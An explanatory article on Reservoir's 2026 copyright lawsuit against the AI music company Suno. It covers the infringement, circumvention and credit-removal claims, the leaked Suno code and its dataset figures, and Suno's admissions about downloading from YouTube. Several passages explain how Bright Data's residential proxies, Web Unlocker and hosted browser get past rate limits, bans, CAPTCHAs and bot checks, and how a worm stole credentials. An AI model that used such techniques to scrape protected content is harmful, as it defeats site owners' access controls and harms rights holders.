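# Leaked code and Bright Data proxies as evidence in Reservoir's 2026 copyright suit against Suno

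## The lawsuit and the claims it makes

Reservoir, a New York music publisher, filed the copyright lawsuit *Reservoir Media Management v. Suno* on 21 October 2026 in the US federal district court for the Northern District of California. It accuses Suno of copying 1,050 songs without a licence for its AI song generator, and of getting past the technical defences of YouTube and other services to collect them. Its account of how Suno collected the songs relies partly on leaked Suno source code, which a hacker took and the news site 404 Media reported on in July 2026. Suno had not answered the allegations by 22 October, according to *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026), an entry on PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

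A Suno user types a short description, and the service returns a complete song with instruments, singing and lyrics. Some use is free, but full use requires a monthly subscription. The company, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built its AI model from training data, the recordings, lyrics and descriptions from which the model learns. Gerencia 360 Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) gives Suno's user count as above ten million and its valuation as $5.4 billion after a funding round in June 2026. Reservoir's lawyers filed that complaint against Suno for Gerencia, a Latin-music company, seven weeks before Reservoir's suit.

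Reservoir owns and licenses songs, and three related companies are suing. Reservoir Media Management, Inc., an American company whose parent is listed on the Nasdaq, owns Reservoir Media Management (UK) Limited, which in turn owns Shapiro, Bernstein & Co. Limited. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026) lists Joni Mitchell's "Both Sides Now", Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" and Madonna's "Papa Don't Preach" among the songs at issue. Reservoir supports that trade publication's explainer series, according to a notice in its *3 things you might have missed in the major labels’ Suno lawsuit*.

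The complaint, case number 3:26-cv-12305, is 28 pages long and demands a jury trial. Exhibit A lists the 1,050 songs. According to *Reservoir sues Suno for $157.5m over 1,050 songs in AI training data* (Rijo, 2026), Reservoir states that it wholly owns or exclusively controls the US copyright in every song, and that every song is registered at the US Copyright Office. Songs often have several co-owners, so listing only songs it controls leaves less room to dispute Reservoir's right to sue. American works must also be registered before their owners can sue for infringement. Gerencia had to split its catalogue for this reason. It claims infringement of only 444 registered works, and brings its other claims over those and 730 unregistered works.

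Bright Data features heavily in the complaint but is not a party to the case. The Israeli firm, which has an American subsidiary, sells tools for scraping, the automated collection of large amounts of material from websites. It also sells access to proxies, intermediary computers that relay requests so that websites receive the proxy's address instead of the sender's. Reservoir alleges that Suno used both. As Rijo points out, Reservoir asks the court to rule against Suno alone, although Gerencia had named Bright Data as a defendant in August.

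Several others had sued Suno before Reservoir did, including Universal, Sony, Concord and the German collecting society GEMA, according to Schwarzkopp's *Reservoir Media verklagt Suno* (2026). The most relevant American case is *UMG Recordings v. Suno*, which the major record companies brought in Massachusetts in June 2024. Warner has since settled, and the plaintiffs in UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) are companies of the Universal and Sony groups. Reservoir sued in California instead. Gerencia justifies the same choice by citing Suno's new San Francisco office and its use of Oracle servers, some of them in San Jose. The two courts sit under different courts of appeals, so a ruling in Massachusetts may persuade the California judge but will not bind the court.

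On the day it sued Suno, Reservoir also sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in the same court. That case concerns the lyrics of 853 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Independent publisher Reservoir sues Anthropic over lyrics to 853 songs* (2026).

### The song and the recording

A piece of recorded music has two copyrights under American law. One covers the composition, which is the melody, harmony and words a songwriter writes. The other covers the sound recording, which is the particular performance a singer and producer captured. Publishers generally hold the first and record companies the second. Joni Mitchell wrote "Both Sides Now", Judy Collins released it on an album in 1967, and Mitchell recorded it herself in 1969. Those are two recordings of one composition, and every later cover adds another recording.

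Reservoir is suing over compositions. The labels, as WBUR (2026) reported, sued over their artists' recorded works.

Copying a recording nevertheless copies the song, because the recorded sounds include the tune and usually the words. The Copyright Act gives the owner of a composition the exclusive right to reproduce it in any object that stores sounds, so a person who downloads Collins's version without permission copies both her recording and Mitchell's composition. Someone who copies the words from a lyrics website copies part of the composition but no recording.

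This makes Reservoir's task easier in one respect. A record company has to show that Suno copied a recording the company owns, while Reservoir can rely on any recording of the composition, including a live take or a stranger's cover on YouTube. According to an article on the website of the law firm Crowell & Moring, when the labels cited "Johnny B. Goode" in their case, Suno answered that countless other recordings of it exist and that the composition belongs to BMG and another publisher, neither of which was suing. Suno can't give that answer for the songs in Exhibit A, because Reservoir is suing over the compositions themselves.

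A recording copyright covers duplication of the recorded sounds themselves, so a close imitation with new singers does not infringe it. But the composition copyright covers new performances of the same melody, which matters here because Suno's product generates new audio.

### The three counts

The basic claim is direct copyright infringement, meaning that Suno made the copies itself rather than helping someone else make them. Training an AI model on a song can involve several copies, which Gerencia lists separately in its parallel complaint: the download, the assembly of downloads into a dataset, the permanent copy on a server, and the processing of the dataset during training. Suno can be liable without bad intent, which affects only the size of the damages. It would not be liable if its copying was fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying if a court finds it justified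 after weighing four statutory factors.

Reservoir's circumvention claim rests on section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section makes it unlawful to get past a technical measure that controls access to a protected work, and this is a separate violation from copying the work. According to PayAuthors' summary of the complaint, Reservoir alleges that Suno did this in two ways. The first is stream ripping, which means saving audio to a file when a service offers it only for streaming. Suno allegedly ripped audio from YouTube with the open-source download program YT-DLP and its predecessor YT-DL, defeating YouTube's "rolling cipher", which the record labels say hides the address of the underlying media file. The second is scraping with Bright Data's tools, which allegedly took Suno past logins, paywalls and defences against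 bots. Others have made the stream-ripping accusation before. The labels asked to add it to their own case in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Record Labels Ask to Add ‘Stream Ripping’ Claim in AI Music Suit* (2025), and a group of independent artists alleged both infringement and circumvention in a suit that Loeb & Loeb (2026) summarised.

In the remaining count, Reservoir alleges that the scraping tools left the credits behind when they took the music and lyrics. Credits are a form of copyright management information (CMI), the data attached to a work that identifies it, such as its title, writers, owner and copyright notice. Section 1202 forbids intentionally removing CMI without authority, as well as distributing copies from which someone has removed it. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant removed the information on purpose and knew, or had reasonable grounds to know,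 that the removal would make infringement easier or help to hide it. If a program dropped a songwriter's name by accident, the first requirement would not be met.

### What Reservoir must show now and what it must prove later

A US lawsuit begins with the pleading stage, when a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss claims before anyone produces evidence. The Supreme Court set the test for dismissal in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, disregards bare legal conclusions, and asks whether those facts make it plausible that the defendant is liable. Liability must be more than conceivable, but it doesn't have to be probable.

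Reservoir has not seen Suno's training data, so much of its case at this stage is inference. It argues that Suno has described such a broad dataset, and Reservoir's songs are so widely available, that copying is "a near certainty", as quoted by Rijo. Judges often accept such reasoning early in a case, when the defendant holds the decisive records. Gerencia cites an October 2025 ruling in the publisher Concord's suit against Anthropic, in which a judge of the same district court found similar credit-removal allegations sufficient for the pleading stage.

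If the claims survive that stage, the court has still decided none of the facts, and the case moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. Reservoir must then prove its claims by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. For infringement, it must prove ownership and copying. Because the claim concerns 1,050 separate works, a finding that Suno copied music in bulk would not establish which of those works it copied. For circumvention, Reservoir must prove that a particular measure controlled access to its works and that Suno got past it. For the CMI claim, it must prove the two states of mind as well as the removal. Suno has the burden of proving fair use.

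Early in the suit, when the judge assumes the alleged facts are true, a news report about stolen source code can help make an allegation plausible. A jury can later consider the code itself only if Reservoir shows that it is genuine and meets the rules of evidence, or if Suno hands over the same material in discovery.

### What Reservoir wants apart from money

Reservoir puts its total damages at about $186 million. It also asks for three court orders that could affect Suno's business more than a payment would.

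Reservoir wants an injunction, a court order that Suno could be held in contempt for disobeying. Winning an infringement claim does not guarantee one. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff seeking a permanent injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. Reservoir cites Suno's licensing deals with Warner, BMG and Believe to show that a market for training licences exists. Those deals could make the second requirement harder to meet, because a working market suggests that money could make up for the harm.

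Reservoir also wants an accounting of all of Suno's training data and scraping, according to PayAuthors. The accounting would show whether these songs were in the dataset, which is the central factual question of the case. But because it is a remedy, it would come only at the end of the case, and Reservoir will need most of the same information in discovery to reach a judgment.

Reservoir's most drastic request is that unauthorised copies be impounded or destroyed. The passage, quoted by Music Business Worldwide, covers copies in "training datasets, internal repositories, model weights, and server infrastructure". Gerencia's complaint contains the identical phrase, so it looks like the lawyers' standard text rather than a demand written for Reservoir's songs. Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Round Hill’s Suno and Anthropic lawsuits* reports that Round Hill, another music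 company, has also asked for model weights to be impounded.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. Removing the influence of 1,050 songs from finished weights is far harder than deleting audio files from a server, so an order that covered the weights could force Suno to withdraw a model and train another. Reservoir would first have to show that the weights fall under section 503 of the Copyright Act, which lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to reproduce them. A dataset of audio files easily fits that description. Whether the weights do depends on whether the songs can be recovered from them, which a record of how Suno downloaded the songs doesn't show.

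## What the leaked code contains and how it became public

Almost everything the public knows about the leaked code comes from one hacker and one news article. The hacker, who uses the name ellie.191, claims to have gained access to Suno through a single employee with the help of Shai-Hulud, a worm (a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to the next). Shai-Hulud is a supply-chain attack, so it reaches people inside software they install from a source they trust. It then collects their logins for cloud services and for GitHub, where many companies store their source code.

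Have I Been Pwned, an online register of data breaches, dates the break-in to 25 November 2025 in its entry *Suno* (2026). According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals*, Suno noticed the break-in that month but decided that privacy law did not require it to notify customers individually. The theft therefore stayed out of the news for almost eight months.

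404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* made the hack public on 15 July 2026. According to MusicRadar's *Suno scraped millions of songs from YouTube, Deezer and stock music libraries*, the hacker had approached 404 Media and given it source code and customer information. When asked for a motive, the hacker, ellie.191, gave only "I like to hack anything and everything."

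### Nine datasets and two million clips

The code appears to date from 2023 and 2024, the period of Suno's early models, so even the newest of it was most of a year old when the hacker took it. Version 3, the first to become widely available, came out in March 2024, and version 5.5 came out in March 2026, according to Gerencia 360 Music.

404 Media found scraping instructions in the files, along with notes on how much audio some of the scraping had produced. Many of the lines it quotes are comments, which programmers write for one another and computers ignore. A comment can be out of date or describe a plan that nobody carried out.

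Comments in one file list the sources that the program will use: "genius_hq, youtube_music, freesound, jamendo, imp, deezer, ytm_tagged". According to the comments, "non-music will be filtered out". Comments in another file give the size of nine datasets in hours. These include Pond5 and MuseScore, which are not in the first list, and "imslp", which is probably the same source as "imp" in the first list.

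| Label in the code | Apparent source | Hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 | 39.9% |
| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 | 29.8% |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock media library | 62,117 | 16.3% |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project | 19,514 | 5.1% |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics website | 17,615 | 4.6% |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 | 3.2% |
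| jamendo | Jamendo, a music licensing platform | 3,726 | 1.0% |
| free sound | Freesound, a sound library | 410 | 0.1% |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet-music service | 103 | under 0.1% |

The hours add up to 381,813, or about 43.6 years of continuous playback. If "ytm" stands for YouTube Music, as it seems to, the two YouTube datasets account for 266,041 of those hours, or about 70%.

The amount of distinct audio could be considerably smaller, because the datasets may overlap. "ytm_tagged" could be a separate collection, or a larger version of youtube_music with descriptive tags added. If it includes all of youtube_music, the total falls to 267,934 hours, or 30.6 years, and YouTube's share falls to 57%. A popular song could also appear in each of the YouTube, Deezer and Genius datasets.

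According to a file called "youtube_music", Suno had ingested 2,013,545 music clips by the time the file was last updated. Most were probably whole tracks rather than short excerpts, since dividing the 113,879 hours by the number of clips gives an average of about 3.4 minutes, the length of an ordinary song.

That calculation assumes the count and the hours describe the same dataset at about the same time. 404 Media found them in different files, and Suno's programmers may have updated one long after the other. The result is about the length of a song, which is some evidence that the two figures match, since unrelated numbers would be unlikely to produce it.

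At the same average length, the nine datasets would hold about 6.8 million tracks in total. Suno has told the court in the labels' case that its training data included tens of millions of recordings, so the list must cover only part of the collection, or an early stage of it.

Another lawsuit allows a rough check on one of the smaller figures in the code, 3,726 hours. Jamendo sued Suno on 29 June 2026, sixteen days before the 404 Media article. Jamendo alleged that Suno had trained on a dataset of roughly 55,600 tracks licensed only for non-commercial academic use, Music Business Worldwide reported. Dividing the hours by the number of tracks gives about four minutes a track, as expected if the lawsuit and the code concern the same dataset, though any total from about 2,500 to 4,500 hours would also have looked plausible.

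The Pond5 figure also implies large-scale collection. At 3.4 minutes per track, 62,117 hours would be about 1.1 million tracks, or 44% of the 2.5 million music tracks Pond5 advertises. Stock tracks are often shorter than pop songs, so Suno may have taken more.

The Genius entry is harder to interpret because Genius does not host songs. Apple Music subscribers can play tracks through its pages, so Suno may have taken the audio that way. It may also have paired lyrics from Genius with audio from elsewhere. 404 Media could not tell from the files exactly how Suno had scraped the platforms other than YouTube.

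### Vocals, podcasts and proxies

Some of the code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to find singing without instruments. Other code used PodcastIndex, an online directory, to identify 420,000 podcasts with at least five half-hour episodes each. Suno sought to download roughly a million hours of these podcasts, more than two and a half times the combined length of the nine music datasets.

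The million-hour figure looks like a target rather than a measurement. Five half-hour episodes from each of 420,000 podcasts would total 1.05 million hours, so a programmer could have calculated it before downloading anything. The list of nine datasets has no entry for podcasts.

404 Media cautiously described the link to Bright Data. *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes 404 Media as writing that the code "suggested that Suno was using proxies to scrape songs from YouTube" through the company. 404 Media could have based this on the login details of a working Bright Data account, which would be strong evidence, or on a stray comment, which would be weak evidence.

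The passage is only about YouTube, but Gerencia's complaint cites the article to support its claim that Suno used Bright Data's proxies to scrape YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. According to Music Business Worldwide, Reservoir makes the same allegation and cites the same article. The lawyers seem to have combined the article's list of platforms that Suno scraped with its description of the proxies Suno used for YouTube.

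404 Media wrote that the data confirmed the record industry's accusation that Suno had ripped songs directly from YouTube. The dataset names and the proxy reference support the view that Suno took audio from the site in bulk, but they don't show how its software dealt with the rolling cipher.

Reservoir's complaint also alleges that one of Suno's automated workflows for YouTube Music produced 2,057,486 artist records, according to Music Business Worldwide. These records are database entries for performers, not recordings, whereas the 2,013,545 clips are pieces of audio.

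There are slightly fewer clips in youtube_music than artist records, and many artists must have more than one song there. Unless the two numbers come from very different dates, a large share of the listed artists had no clip in youtube_music. The workflow may have built a directory that Suno used to look for songs, in which case an artist's entry would not show that Suno had downloaded any of that artist's music. Such a directory would also be compatible with Suno's statement that it does not use artist names as a category of training metadata, because a program can find a song through its artist and then leave the name out of the description that the model learns from.

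### Who has examined the code

404 Media read the files that ellie.191 provided and quoted from them. It relied on the hacker's account of the break-in, part of which it was able to check. The hacker supplied a sample of customer records, and some of those customers confirmed they had signed up with their phone numbers and that Suno had never told them of a breach.

The Have I Been Pwned entry is further evidence that someone stole customer data. It covers about 55.3 million email addresses and tens of thousands of payment records. The 404 Media article mentioned only "hundreds of thousands" of customers. The customer records do not prove that the code is genuine. Suno's response is better evidence of that, because the company told 404 Media that the incident had "primarily involved outdated source code". So an intruder did obtain Suno's code, but the statement does not confirm 404 Media's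 interpretation of it.

Other outlets repeated the story without any sign of having seen the files, and some stated its claims with more certainty. SC Media's *Suno AI music generator reportedly hacked, source code allegedly reveals data scraping* (2026) kept the qualifiers "reportedly" and "allegedly" in its headline and credited the news site TechCrunch. The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built* presented the use of Bright Data as fact and added a purpose, "to slip past YouTube’s defences". Ross (2026), in *AI music generator Suno scraped “millions of songs” from YouTube and Deezer*, wrote that Suno had used the two million clips to train its models. The file records them only as ingested, and Suno could have discarded some before training.

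The court filings also repeat the figures. Gerencia's complaint describes the youtube_music files as over two million clips "of approximately 113,879 hours", or thirteen years of music, and cites only 404 Media. Round Hill's complaint against Suno combines the same two numbers, as Music Business Worldwide reported. 404 Media took the numbers from separate files and did not combine them, though they probably belong together. Their repetition in several lawsuits does not independently confirm them.

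It is less clear whether anyone has published the code. teiss' *Suno data breach exposed personal information of more than 55 million users* reported that the stolen data "appeared online" before 404 Media wrote about it, but did not specify whether this included the code or only the customer records. Gerencia's complaint mentions a "public release" and cites the 404 Media article for it. Troy Hunt, the founder of Have I Been Pwned, described the contents of the customer records, so those reached at least one outsider. No independent programmer or second newsroom has given a similar account of the code, and none of the coverage points to a public copy. 404 Media therefore appears to be the only outlet that has examined it, and anyone else checking the figures has to rely on the short passages in its article.

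## Reservoir's case: from the code and the proxies to its songs

Reservoir has no access to Suno's training data, so it has to infer from a general account of how Suno collected music that Suno copied 1,050 particular songs. It begins with Suno's August 2024 answer to the complaint in the labels' case, in which Suno (2024) wrote that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality that are accessible ...". Reservoir adds that its songs are on the major streaming services, that the leaked code lists services Suno scraped, and that Suno used Bright Data's tools to get past those services' defences. It concludes that Suno almost certainly copied its songs.

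Some of these steps have much better support than others:

| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Suno trained on nearly all good-quality music on the open internet | Suno's answer of August 2024 |
| Reservoir's songs are on the major streaming services | Reservoir's knowledge of its own licences |
| Suno took audio from YouTube | Suno's court filings and the 404 Media report |
| Suno scraped Deezer and Genius | The 404 Media report |
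| Suno used Bright Data's proxies on YouTube | The 404 Media report |
| Suno used the proxies on Deezer and Genius too, along with other Bright Data tools | Inference |
| The tools took Suno past logins and paywalls | Inference from what the tools can do |
| Suno copied Reservoir's songs | Inference from the other steps |

### What Suno said in 2024

The labels had tried to show that Suno trained on their recordings by giving it the lyrics of famous songs and pointing to similarities in the results. Suno disputed the method but wrote that it was "no secret" that the tens of millions of recordings it had used "presumably included" some of the labels' own. It said that a tool that makes music in established genres has to learn from earlier examples, "essentially as many as can be located". The sentence about essentially all music files comes next.

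The context helps Reservoir because Suno was describing a policy of taking everything it could find. That makes it harder for Suno to argue now that it happened to pass over well-known songs.

Suno drew an inference much like Reservoir's. It told the court that the case was "not a 'whodunnit'", because many Universal recordings were probably in the data "given the massive size of the catalog". But Reservoir needs the stronger conclusion that each song listed in Exhibit A was copied, and a dataset could contain most of a publisher's catalogue and still lack some of those songs.

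Suno's statement is evidence in the California case, but Suno can explain or qualify it, because a factual admission in a pleading normally binds a party only in the lawsuit where it was made. Still, Reservoir can use the statement far more easily than the leaked code. Suno's lawyers signed and filed the document, so nobody will dispute that it is genuine, and the hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statement when an opponent offers it.

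404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained* noted in 2024 that Suno had not explained exactly how it scraped the songs. The Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, still called the filing "a major concession". The leaked code matters to Reservoir largely because it shows some of how the scraping was done.

### From the open internet to 1,050 songs

According to Rijo, Reservoir argues that a dataset as broad as the one Suno described "necessarily includes" its works, which Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Amazon Music, SoundCloud and Tidal carry under licence.

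That is a strong argument for the most famous songs, partly because Reservoir owns compositions. If Suno had collected a random half of all the recordings online, a composition with only one recording would have a 50% chance of being in the training data. One with ten recordings would have a 99.9% chance, since Suno would have had to miss all ten. Several songs named in the complaint are jazz standards with far more recordings than that, including Billy Strayhorn's "Lush Life" and Miles Davis's "So What".

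Others, such as Drowning Pool's "Bodies" and Finger Eleven's "Paralyzer", are known mainly from one hit recording. The argument also applies to them, because a hit is easy to find and fans upload it repeatedly. It is weakest for any obscure songs among the 1,050, which may have a single recording that few people have uploaded.

Gerencia 360 Music made the same argument in August but called copying "very likely", while Reservoir calls it "a near certainty". The stronger wording may reflect Reservoir's better-known catalogue. Reservoir also had newer evidence, because on 1 September, the day after Gerencia sued, Suno (2026) filed a new answer in the labels' case admitting that audio for its training data had been downloaded from YouTube with YT-DLP.

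Gerencia also cites AI Watchdog, a tool from *The Atlantic* for searching datasets that AI companies have used, and says many of its works appear in them. That makes it more plausible that an AI developer would have the songs, but Suno may not have used those datasets.

### Where the code meets Reservoir's list

YouTube is the only one of Reservoir's six services that appears among the sources 404 Media found in the code. The passages 404 Media published don't mention Spotify, Amazon Music, SoundCloud or Tidal. Apple Music has at most an indirect connection, through the tracks its subscribers can play on Genius.

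Reservoir's best-supported link between the services and its songs is therefore YouTube. The code records more than two million clips from YouTube Music, and Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube. This part of the argument does not depend on Reservoir proving anything about Bright Data.

Genius could matter because it publishes lyrics, which are part of what Reservoir owns. PayAuthors lists lyrics platforms among the sites that Reservoir says Suno scraped with Bright Data's tools.

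### How Bright Data's tools work

Websites often limit how many requests they accept from one internet address in a given time, and may ban an address that exceeds the limit. If a site allowed one download a minute per address, fetching two million clips from a single address would take about 3.8 years. With a thousand addresses, it would take less than a day and a half.

Bright Data rents out access to residential addresses, which belong to household internet connections. Its residential network has more than 400 million addresses a month, according to the company's *Proxy Infrastructure*. It also offers data-centre addresses, which are faster but easier for a website to recognise as belonging to a scraper. Bright Data recommends residential addresses to customers whose other proxies are often blocked. Switching between residential addresses helps customers get around bans and rate limits,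 according to Bright Data's *Residential Proxies*, because each address makes only a few requests and looks like an ordinary visitor. Customers can also choose the country or city a request appears to come from, which can get around regional restrictions.

A proxy does not get anyone past a login. If a site requires an account, a request from a new address still needs one.

Many websites also try to work out whether a visitor is a person. They may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easier for people than for programs, or examine the browser's "fingerprint", the technical details that distinguish one browser from another. Bright Data sells a tool called Web Unlocker for getting past these checks. When a customer sends it the address of a page, the tool chooses a proxy network, makes the request resemble one from a real user's browser, solves any CAPTCHA, and tries again with different settings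 if the site refuses. Bright Data advertises a 98% success rate and charges only for successful requests.

Bright Data offers Web Unlocker for "any public web page", so customers should not expect it to open pages that require a password or subscription they lack. It returns either the page's HTML (the code that contains its text and layout) or a structured version of the data. That would suit copying lyrics from Genius better than songs from YouTube. For YouTube audio, it would be more natural to download with YT-DLP and relay its requests through the proxies.

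The hosted browser, now called Browser API (formerly Scraping Browser), is a copy of Chrome running on Bright Data's computers. A customer's program controls it remotely, and can click, scroll and fill in forms. The browser is useful for pages that show their contents only after running code in the visitor's browser. It uses residential proxies by default and handles bot checks automatically.

The hosted browser can fill in forms, so it could in principle log in to an account. But Bright Data disables password entry by default, saying this keeps customers from scraping data behind a login. To get an exception, a customer must pass a check of its business and then get approval from the compliance department. Until a customer passes the check, Bright Data also blocks pages that a site's robots.txt file lists as off limits to automated visitors. These current rules may have been different in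 2023 and 2024, when Suno apparently wrote the leaked code.

### What the proxies say about Suno's intentions

Reservoir can make a good argument about intent from the proxies alone. A company that pays for proxies and sets them up to download songs in bulk probably expects the website to slow it down or block it. Proxies have innocent uses, such as checking how an advertisement looks in another country, but those would not explain why Suno's code used them to scrape music. If 404 Media read the code correctly, Suno probably knew that YouTube would try to stop downloading on this scale.

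Reservoir alleges, in PayAuthors' summary, that Bright Data's proxies and unblocking tools bypassed logins and paywalls. This goes further than 404 Media's reporting, which mentioned only proxies, and only for YouTube. Even if Suno also bought Web Unlocker or the hosted browser, Reservoir would still need evidence that Suno used one of them to get into a site it had no right to enter.

Gerencia's complaint shows how the lawyers fill this gap. Gerencia alleges that extracting the songs required getting past "authentication gates, subscription paywalls, rate limiting, CAPTCHA challenges, and robots.txt access restrictions". It makes the underlying claim that Suno got its songs this way "upon information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but cannot confirm first-hand. It also leaves open whether Suno ran the tools or Bright Data ran them on Suno's behalf. Gerencia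 dropped Bright Data as a defendant on 19 October, according to PayAuthors' *Round Hill Music and Gerencia 360 Music drop web-scraping company Bright Data* (2026), but is still suing Suno.

One technical claim in Gerencia's complaint looks doubtful. It says the hosted browser displays pages "without the headers and footers", where credits often appear. Bright Data's documentation describes a managed version of Chrome and mentions no such feature. The lawyers may have misunderstood "headless", programmers' term for a browser that runs without a visible window. A headless browser still loads the whole page, including any credits at the top or bottom.

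### "Abiding by paywalls"

Suno's 2024 sentence about its use of essentially all music files continued, "abiding by paywalls, password protections, and the like". Reservoir accepts what Suno said about the breadth of its data but alleges that the part about paywalls is false. It can do both, because a plaintiff may rely on an opponent's damaging admission without believing the excuse attached to it.

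The code gives Reservoir some reason to doubt that Suno obtained its music without passing a paywall. It lists more than 74,000 hours of audio from Deezer and Pond5 combined, and both services require payment, as Music Business Worldwide pointed out.

Suno could have collected audio that was open to everyone, since Deezer offers free 30-second previews and stock libraries generally let customers listen before they buy. It could also have gained access as a paying customer, though downloading music in bulk to train an AI model could still have broken the terms of service.

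Reservoir says that all six streaming services require "some form of account registration, subscription, or other access credentials to use". This supports the circumvention claim, since a login is a way of controlling access. But it weakens the inference that Suno copied the songs, because music behind a login is not on the open internet in the sense Suno seems to have meant. If Suno did respect passwords and paywalls, its admission would not cover songs available only on such services.

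Reservoir does not face this difficulty over copying from YouTube, because anyone can play most music videos there without an account, despite what the complaint says about access credentials. But Suno could also have reached those videos without bypassing a login or a paywall, so Reservoir's circumvention claim for YouTube depends on the rolling cipher and the site's defences against bots.

Reservoir does not have to choose between these accounts yet, because federal procedure allows a plaintiff to plead alternative versions of the facts, even inconsistent ones. But to prove that Suno bypassed a login or paywall, Reservoir will need records showing which service a song came from and whether Suno had an account there.

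## Suno's position and what it has admitted

In the labels' Massachusetts case, Suno admits that some of its training audio came from YouTube through the download program YT-DLP, but denies that this was unlawful. No reply to Reservoir's complaint had been found by 6 December 2026, so the best indications of what Suno will argue in the California court are its Massachusetts filings and its statement to 404 Media about the leak.

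### The statement about the leak

Suno's spokesperson called the break-in "a limited security incident that was quickly contained" and said the outdated code was "no longer in use at Suno", Music Business Worldwide reported in July. The code's age does little to rebut Reservoir's claims, because the lawsuit is about how Suno built its models, and a record of that would be in files from 2023 and 2024.

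The spokesperson said the models had learned from "publicly available music files and related metadata" on third-party websites. A file can be publicly available and still under copyright, as most music on YouTube is, so this description fits much of what 404 Media reported. It fits less well with full-length tracks from Deezer or Pond5, if Suno took those. In the parts of the statement that Music Business Worldwide quotes, the spokesperson named no websites, did not dispute the list of datasets and did not mention Bright Data.

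The spokesperson also said Suno had filed the training-data disclosure that California requires. The state's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including where the data came from and whether any of it is under copyright. Developers don't have to list individual works, so even a thorough disclosure would not show whether Suno had copied "Both Sides Now".

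### How Suno came to name YouTube

Suno's August 2024 answer to the labels referred to music on "the open Internet" but did not name a source, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*. The labels' trade body was already accusing Suno and its rival Udio of "months of evading and misleading", as quoted in Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*.

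In May 2025, Suno also disclosed to the labels that it had taken audio from YouTube with download tools including YT-DL and YT-DLP. Music Business Worldwide found the disclosure in an order by F. Dennis Saylor IV, the judge in the labels' case. The labels knew about the downloads fourteen months before 404 Media published its article, and they asked to add their stream-ripping claim two months before the hacker broke in, so they did not need the leak to make the accusation. The leak did give outsiders like Reservoir a public account of the downloading.

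On 1 September 2026, Suno formally admitted that "audio data was obtained from YouTube" for training "using YT-DLP". It was responding to paragraph 49 of the labels' amended complaint, which alleged that Suno used YT-DL and YT-DLP to get past YouTube's encryption and "scrape copyrighted recordings". Suno denied any legal conclusions in the paragraph and said it lacked the knowledge to respond to the rest.

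Suno made the same admission on 20 October, the day before Reservoir sued, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). The labels had filed their second suit on 18 September over another 60,202 recordings, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

The sentence in paragraph 49 is passive, so it leaves open who ran the program. In five other places in the September answer, Suno admits that it "obtained audio data from YouTube." Suno could still say that a contractor did the downloading, but it could hardly deny that the audio was for its own use.

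### What the admission leaves out

The formal admission is narrower than what Suno told the labels in 2025 because it omits YT-DL, and it gives no dates or quantities. Suno does not admit in the September answer to copying any particular recording, and it denies that similarities between its output and the labels' recordings show that it trained on those recordings.

Suno's answer also leaves open what YT-DLP did to YouTube's defences. Suno says it "presently lacks knowledge" of what YouTube intended in designing any particular technology. The federal rules treat that response as a denial, so the labels still have to prove the allegation. How YT-DLP handles the rolling cipher is a separate question, which Suno's engineers could answer by reading the program's open-source code.

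The September answer does not mention Bright Data, Deezer or Genius. Suno comes closest to discussing another source in paragraph 50, where it admits only that an article the labels cite "refers to 'private datasets'". PayAuthors' summary of the October answer mentions no source except YouTube.

This silence is weak evidence either way. A defendant answers a complaint paragraph by paragraph and has no duty to volunteer facts, and the labels built their stream-ripping claim around YouTube before the leak. The California complaints, however, contain allegations about Bright Data. If Suno has to answer one of those complaints, it must admit the allegations, deny them or say that it doesn't know. Saying it doesn't know would be odd, because a company should know whether it bought a service.

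Suno has also become less specific about its sources in one respect. In 2024 it said that it had respected paywalls and passwords. In its numbered responses of September 2026, it says only that the recordings were "gathered from publicly available sources". It has not withdrawn the earlier statement, and its list of defences incorporates the introduction to the 2024 answer. Still, the responses came seven weeks after 404 Media reported that Suno's code listed two paid services, and they were a good opportunity to repeat the claim if Suno was confident that it had respected every paywall.

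Suno has also tried to keep the exact size of its training data private, referring publicly to "tens of millions" of recordings. When the labels included a total number of audio files in a court filing, Suno asked the judge to seal the figure because it was "intentionally nonpublic", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright lawsuits.

### The defences it has pleaded

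Suno listed thirteen affirmative defences in September 2026, two more than in 2024. An affirmative defence is a reason a defendant should win, or pay less, even if it did what the plaintiff alleges. Lawyers usually plead every one that might apply, because a defendant can lose the right to raise a defence it leaves out. Suno will probably never argue some of its thirteen at trial.

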